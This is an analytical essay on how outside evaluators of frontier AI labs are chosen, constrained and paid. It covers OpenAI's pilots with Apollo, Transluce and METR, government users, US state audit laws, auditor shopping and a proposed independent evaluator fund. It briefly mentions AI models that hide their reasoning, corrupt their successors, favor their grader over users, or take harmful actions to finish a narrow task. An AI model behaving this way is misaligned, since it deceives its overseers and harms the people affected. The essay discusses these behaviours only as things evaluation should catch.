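Employees may also keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers accused of sharing information with METR. The company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. OpenAI called the matter a "significant breach of trust" in an October 9 statement.

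The researchers dispute this, saying that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*, 2026). They also warn that the firings may have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, 2026).

Both sides could be partly right. Talking to METR may have been part of the researchers' jobs, and they may still have told METR something that OpenAI's rules didn't allow them to share. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what the researchers shared and what their managers had approved.

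The warning about a chilling effect is plausible in either case. An employee who isn't sure what is allowed has a new reason to avoid even permitted conversations. If the ten employees in the example became so nervous that each had only a 5% chance of speaking up, the evaluator's chance of hearing about the fault would fall from 89% to 40%, even with no restriction on whom it could talk to. The list of approved employees might help, because people on it at least know they are allowed to talk.

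### What OpenAI can remove from a report

Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on whether training rewards subversion and the other on tests, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind the finding.

Those terms are better than the ones METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI had the right to block some conclusions. But removing the evidence for a conclusion can still make it much less convincing. Suppose Apollo concludes that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning, and OpenAI removes the examples as trade secrets. The conclusion would remain, but a skeptical reader would have to take Apollo's word for it.

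Apollo is allowed to say how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the pilot. They make it harder for OpenAI to remove something without anyone noticing, though they don't restore the missing evidence.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The restriction on internal models could matter more. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often long before a release. A misaligned model might, for example, try to corrupt its successor. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests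 had missed deception in a model used only internally, it couldn't publish that result.

Transluce will still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is supposed to oversee the company independently. It will also publish a record of what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. That record could be as informative as the findings, because readers would have good reason to worry if Transluce noticed something odd and OpenAI then refused its request to look closer.

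The companies can also influence when a finding comes out. In September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before publication. This is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could use, and it could make a report more useful, since the evaluator could check the repair and describe it. But without a firm deadline, a company could use the delay to launch a model before the finding is published.

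### The conditions evaluators asked for

Evaluators had described what they wanted before OpenAI signed anything. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18, has more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Several work for evaluators, though everyone signed in a personal capacity. OpenAI's November terms meet some of their conditions and miss others:

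| What the signatories want | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have no other significant business with the company, and no payment depends on their findings | Transluce takes no payment, while Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Companies invite several organizations with different expertise | OpenAI invited four, with different subjects |
| Companies can redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, and announced no date when this ends |
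| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and the board's committee, but announced no protection of this kind |
| Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees | Transluce calls its access not comparable even to "employee-like" access |

OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, says the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. She may be right about particular claims. An evaluator checking OpenAI's tests for deception doesn't need its sales forecasts. But the letter's standard already allows for this, since it is the access that a company's own senior staff would have when doing a comparable risk assessment.

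Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, and two of his colleagues signed the letter. Eight weeks later Transluce announced a pilot that gave it much less than the minimum they had called for. Apollo also took part on terms below its own standards. Both decisions were probably sensible, because each organization could expect to learn more inside OpenAI than outside it. Transluce and OpenAI also plan to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and broader access.

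But their decisions show how little bargaining power an evaluator has. OpenAI would have had to offer better terms or openly abandon Altman's pledge if all four had refused, but it could have carried on with three if only one had, leaving out the organization with the highest standards. Transluce also risks losing a possible second assessment if its first report is harsh.

The Forum's AEF-1 standard addresses the smaller problem of comparing evaluations without having to interpret each contract. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. METR and SecureBio have also begun to use it, which the letter presents as early adoption. All three organizations already had policies on independence or a habit of disclosing their terms, so their adoption provides little evidence on whether AEF-1 would change how a less careful evaluator behaves.

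Documenting a condition doesn't improve it, either. A report can comply with AEF-1 and still come from someone who hopes to be invited back, as Bak-Coleman objected. The open letter's signatories seem to recognize this, since they want conditions like theirs to be "standardized, codified, and enforced". For now, only evaluators who are willing to turn down an invitation can enforce them.

### Who has to respond

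Neither the letter's five conditions nor the terms that Transluce announced require a developer to act on a finding. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and the board's committee when it disagrees about access, redactions or other conditions, and the committee will read the full report.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a more demanding design for these assessments, in which they run continuously, evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and everyone knows in advance how to escalate a concern. Apollo's two reports in four months would roughly match that pace. Transluce's six weeks, which include Christmas, are closer to a single inspection. A company can wait for a single inspection to end, but it would find it harder to ignore evaluators who report every quarter on whether it has fixed the previous quarter's problems.

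METR's work on one of Anthropic's risk reports shows that a response can be visible even without such a rule. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research. It published two versions of its review, one covering the report as first received and the other covering changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version. An appendix explained the differences, and METR promised a further review if Anthropic's final changes materially affected its opinions.

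Readers can therefore see what METR criticized and check whether Anthropic changed it. This is much better evidence of influence than a company's general thanks to its outside partners. METR also recommends that readers refer to the original review, so the criticism remains visible even if Anthropic corrects the text. However, this evidence is limited because Anthropic can revise a report about risk without reducing the risk.

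An evaluator's contribution is harder to identify when a company has already started fixing the problem. After two incidents involving its models, Anthropic announced plans for an independent review by METR. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists changes that the company had already made, including better systems for containing and monitoring its models, so METR can't be credited with those. Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and on models that rationalized what they did and would take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. METR's review might still find that Anthropic misunderstood what went wrong or that a change didn't work.

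### What an invitation tells the evaluator

When OpenAI invited Apollo inside, Apollo learned that OpenAI expected to gain something from the assessment and was willing to take some risk for it. Apollo also learned that its earlier work hadn't deterred OpenAI from working with it again, even though their joint research had produced an unflattering result. They had found that during training, a model can increasingly favor what its grader wants over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leaders say they prefer.

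But OpenAI would have had reasons to invite outside evaluators even if it thought that embedded assessments taught it little. It needed to answer Anthropic's pledge, meet its commitments to the White House and reassure people after the Hugging Face attack. Faisal adds that the company uses such partnerships to argue against government-led oversight. These reasons explain why OpenAI invited outsiders better than why it chose these four, so its choice of Apollo is better evidence about Apollo than the program's existence is.

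The argument over access gives Apollo newer evidence than OpenAI's invitation, which came before OpenAI knew how hard Apollo would push. A company that gives Apollo more access after a public quarrel, or invites it back after two critical reports, is making a better-informed choice. If OpenAI instead replaced Apollo with a more agreeable evaluator, other evaluators would learn that they could be replaced for complaining.

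For every adverse finding, the evaluators' reports could state whether OpenAI already knew about the problem and what it had planned to do about it. METR's task explicitly includes looking for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. Finding one would be much better evidence of METR's counterfactual effect than confirming what OpenAI's staff already knew. Evaluators could easily record what OpenAI knew and planned during an embedded assessment, but this would be almost impossible to reconstruct from outside a year later.

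Published findings can also reach people who don't depend on OpenAI or Anthropic. In early November, METR published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models. NPR reports that the report prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and that some people in the field called for new regulation. These people used METR's work without having chosen METR, approved its staff or given it tokens. An evaluator that judged the report only by Anthropic's reaction would miss its effect on them.

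The company's response would be the best evidence of whether the assessment made anyone safer. OpenAI might thank METR and publish a summary, which would take little work. It might add the behavior METR found to its own tests, so that staff could check for it in later models. Or it might retrain the model and let METR check the result, which would require expensive computing and could delay a launch. If METR still had access, it could examine the new checkpoints itself instead of relying on OpenAI's description of the repair.

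## Governments and safety institutes as users

A government doesn't sell AI models, so it has no launch to protect when an evaluator reports bad news. Adoption by governments could therefore correct some of the bias in adoption by developers. The European AI Office already buys technical assistance from METR, and the UK AI Security Institute helps fund it. But a government's choice is good evidence that work reduces risk only if the government wants what the public needs, can tell good work from bad, and can act on the results.

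### Whose interests a government pursues

In the invented example of the sabotage audit, the developer lost $5 million by accepting it, while everyone else gained $40 million. A government that cared about all its citizens would want the audit. The AI Security Institute chose its early subjects on roughly this basis, looking for the risks that could do the most harm, such as models helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Such disasters would mostly harm people other than the developer.

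The institute also tried not to duplicate other organizations' work and preferred subjects where a government has special expertise. It might therefore decline an excellent test because another organization was already running a similar one. A safety organization that the institute turns down should ask why before concluding that its work is poor.

A government's priorities can also change. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received a new mandate focused on national security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) notes that CAISI's tasks now include looking for security flaws and hidden backdoors in the AI systems of America's adversaries. CAISI still has testing agreements with American developers, but it may now be more interested in people who can find backdoors in Chinese models than in people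 who can tell whether American models deceive their users.

Some government aims conflict with caution. President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety and, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Most Americans seem to disagree with him about legislation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites a 2026 poll in which 86% favored mandatory independent safety standards for developers, even if AI progressed more slowly. The real figure may be lower, because people find it easy to say yes to a pollster. Even a government that did exactly what its voters wanted would not represent foreigners, who could also die in an engineered pandemic.

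### Whether officials can judge the work

The UK institute is an unusually expert user because it evaluates AI models itself. It assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025. Its staff can rerun an outside organization's test to check the result, and compare the test with their own. They can also use national security information that no nonprofit has. For example, if an evaluator assumes that terrorists would struggle most with growing a virus, the institute may be able to check that assumption against where real plots have failed.

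That makes the institute's support for METR more informative than most donations, but it is still a donation, and the institute could read METR's published research without paying. The European AI Office's contract is closer to an ordinary sale. METR helps the office with its approach and technical methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. The office pays for this help, uses it, judges it and is supposed to represent the people it protects, so it fills nearly all the roles of someone buying for their own use.

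The office probably wanted help because METR knew things the office's own staff didn't. The staff can tell whether METR's advice is clear and arrives on time, but they may not be able to tell whether it is right. If the office renewed the contract after its staff had tried the methods on several models, METR would learn more from the renewal than it did from the first sale. The contract provides only a small part of METR's income, so METR can risk giving advice that the office won't like.

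Even expert officials may share an evaluator's blind spots. Few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and many of them work for developers or for evaluators that developers hire. If officials learned their methods from the same people METR did, their approval is weaker evidence that METR's work is useful than approval from someone trained elsewhere.

The UK institute supplies Inspect, free software for running evaluations. It also writes its own tests in Inspect, so its staff find many of the faults before outsiders report them. METR and Apollo Research both gave up their own software to use Inspect, which is good evidence that it works well, but not that the tests people write in it can detect danger.

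Shared software makes it easier for the institute to judge outsiders' work, because its staff can rerun a test without rebuilding it. It can also spread errors. Inspect lets evaluators use one model to grade another's answers. If that feature had a fault, METR, Apollo and the institute could all make the same mistake, and their matching results would look like independent confirmation.

### Politically acceptable evaluators

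Officials may choose an evaluator for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. In September 2026, as companies and officials considered who should check AI models, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their close ties to AI companies and to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and it has supported much of the work on AI risk.

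One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

The two complaints suggest opposite biases. An evaluator with a spouse on the foundation's board might be too lenient with OpenAI, while one who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might be too quick to see danger. Officials could test for both by asking people from outside these circles to repeat some of METR's work. If they only excluded people with such ties or opinions, they would not find out whether METR's results were wrong.

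Officials could also rule out the best candidate. If ten organizations can do an evaluation and officials exclude six for reasons unrelated to quality, there is a 60% chance that the best one is among the six. The organization they choose will learn that it was acceptable, but not that it was better than those six.

New candidates might still improve the field. Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model writes insecure code. Among the stranger suggestions, Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser wanted the programmer John Carmack to get involved.

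Curi's account contains no sign that METR has lost any government work because of the attacks. But the attacks give evaluators a reason to avoid controversial donors and to say less about extinction. If officials prefer groups that do so, those groups will grow whether or not their tests are any good. This would again be selection for convenience, in this case political convenience.

### What a government can do with a finding

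The UK institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer cooperates. Charnock and colleagues note that the institute and Apollo each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less time than the institute needs for even its quickest round of testing and write-up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the institute could properly test the final version, and the institute had no power to stop the release.

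CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. The European AI Office has more power because it is part of the European Commission, which can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers under the EU's AI Act. An evaluator with the same finding could therefore expect a stronger response from the EU than from the UK or the US, at least if the Commission chose to use these powers.

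A government can also act without changing the model. The UK institute lists preparedness as a benefit of evaluation, because officials who understand models' capabilities can make society more resilient. If an evaluator finds that a model can guide a novice through ordering the parts of a dangerous virus, the developer can make its own model refuse, while a government could require every company that sells synthetic DNA to screen its orders. Screening would also protect people from models whose developers never allowed testing.

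Officials often take up a safety finding without requiring anyone to act on it. In the Belfer Center study, policymakers took up 40 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. An evaluator whose work is mentioned in a minister's speech should find out whether anyone is drafting a rule based on it.

Laws can also set the standard of proof so high that evaluators seldom meet it. Anthropic has proposed a draft bill to Congress under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to involve an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk months after it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, so the government apparently couldn't have required those safeguards under the bill.

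### Three rules that create demand

Governments can also create users by telling developers to find an evaluator. The EU, Illinois and the White House have all done this, with very different degrees of force.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give independent external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but doesn't define these terms. Charnock and colleagues think the lowest standard corresponds to asking the model questions and reading its answers, with minimal information about how the developer made it. They think the highest would let evaluators examine the model's internal workings and retrain it. A developer could therefore offer much less than evaluators want and still argue that it had followed the code.

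In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require an annual audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts in January 2028 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that developers must hire the auditor themselves, and that violations carry civil penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company just above the threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue.

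The auditor's main task is to check whether the developer complies with the law, which requires it to publish a safety framework. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must address catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, evaluations by outsiders and the risks of using models inside the company. These are the right subjects, and the last would include sabotage. But the developer writes the framework, so if it commits to only a brief check for sabotage and carries that out, an honest auditor may have to report that it complied.

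OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes. The law's supporters can't tell from the endorsement alone whether OpenAI wants its rivals to face the same scrutiny or expects the audits to be undemanding.

The White House accord has the least legal force. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

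- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use
- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- a committee of independent board members that oversees everyone else

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, used tougher language when it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

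In early December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company will hire an external auditor by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until January 31 to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to check.

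The White House published these dates four weeks before the hiring deadline. A company with so little time will be tempted to hire whoever is available and easy to work with, so a call this December will tell an evaluator little about how much the company values the evaluator's methods.

### Shopping for an auditor

A legal mandate for audits helps evaluators because developers can no longer do without them. If an evaluator had refused OpenAI's terms for its embedded assessments, OpenAI could have gone ahead without that evaluator. If the law requires an audit and every competent auditor insists on proper access, the developer has to grant it or break the law.

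Refusing may still be cheaper than complying. The hypothetical sabotage audit left the developer $5 million worse off, more than the largest Illinois penalty for a single violation. A company that compared only these amounts would pay the fine, but most would also worry about their reputation and what the state attorney general might do next.

Most developers will presumably comply, so their only remaining choice will be which auditor to hire. *Key Institutional Considerations* describes what happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency wouldn't give a bank's securities the top rating, the bank could take them to another that would. Investors relied on the ratings, and many of the securities later collapsed.

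Shopping around can undermine an audit even if every auditor is honest and equally good. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer has a serious safety fault, and that each auditor independently notices such a fault 80% of the time. A developer without a fault always passes. A developer that fails can quietly try another auditor, and it publishes only the first pass:

| How the developer gets its auditor | Chance that a faulty developer passes | Chance of a fault after a pass |
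|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns one auditor | 20% | 5% |
| It tries up to three | 49% | 11% |
| It tries up to five | 67% | 14% |
| It picks a lax auditor that notices only 20% of faults | 80% | 17% |

Without an audit, the chance of a fault was 20%, and a lax auditor leaves the public hardly better informed. Trying several good auditors is almost as bad, though this would work less well if they all used the same methods, because they would tend to notice the same faults.

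Developers can shop around in this way only if they can hide the audits they fail. Officials could prevent this by requiring every audit to appear in a public register before it begins. It is harder to stop a developer from choosing a lax auditor at the start. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of developers, but doesn't name anyone to decide which auditors qualify.

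In September 2026, California created a way for the state to approve independent verification organizations, or IVOs, expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. But it doesn't require any developer to use one. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits without approving the auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would combine the two approaches by requiring very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an organization licensed through the Commerce Department.

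If most developers freely choose the same auditor under such a law, it may be better than its competitors or just more lenient, so growing demand isn't necessarily a good sign. The auditor could compare how often it and its competitors find serious faults at similar companies. If it finds them far less often, it should worry that developers choose it for its leniency.

### Who should select, pay and oversee evaluators

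*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a November 2026 paper by Kalkar, Chowdhury and two others, proposes to take the choice away from developers. It divides the work as follows:

| Task | Who does it | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which AI systems need an outside evaluation | Legislators | Carry out evaluations |
| Approve evaluators and inspect their work | An oversight body | Carry out evaluations |
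| Collect fees, then assign and pay evaluators | A separately governed fund administrator | See the findings |
| Test the system | An approved evaluator | Sell the developer repairs or advice |
| Pay for the evaluation | The developer | Choose the evaluator or influence the result |
| Settle disputes over access | An arbitration authority | |

Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan. A committee would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing prices. If several evaluators qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a relevant skill, but couldn't pick a replacement.

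The fund would pay the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, and the amount would be the same whether or not it found faults. This resembles the Gujarat reform, in which a central fund paid auditors a flat fee and someone else chose them. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

American companies already pay for scrutiny in similar ways. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund the FDA's review of their trials, and public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. A voluntary fund would be less secure. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. The trust protects the money Meta has given, but the board relies on Meta to add more.

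Under the proposal, the arbitration authority could also order a developer to hand over information it had withheld. If the developer still didn't supply it, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, and the developer wouldn't pass. Under Apollo's current terms with OpenAI, Apollo can report how missing evidence limits its conclusions, but nobody can order OpenAI to supply that evidence.

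The paper suggests testing evaluators by mixing simulated cases with known faults into their routine work, without telling them which cases are tests. The oversight body would also inspect a random sample of each evaluator's work and could withdraw its approval.

Most of these institutions don't exist yet, and politics could also distort them. An administration that wanted the industry to police itself could appoint an oversight body that approved only lenient evaluators, or only those whose politics it liked. Kalkar and her co-authors suggest that the body might need protection from political shifts, and admit that nobody has worked out how to identify evaluators' political or ideological conflicts.

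They also want evaluators to spend much more time on everyday harms and on how businesses and public agencies use AI, for example to screen job applicants. Their own organizations might get some of that work, but they are right that current laws focus on catastrophes. If legislators followed their advice, demand for evaluations could grow greatly without any more people checking models for sabotage. An organization trying to prevent catastrophes would have to count evaluations of everyday harms and uses separately.

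Under this system, an evaluator that kept getting assignments would have better evidence of its competence than one that developers kept inviting back. But the fund administrator would never see the evaluators' findings, so it couldn't favor those whose findings had made people safer. To learn whether its work had made people safer, an evaluator would need to hear from the oversight body and the regulators, who would receive its full report and could see what the developer had changed.
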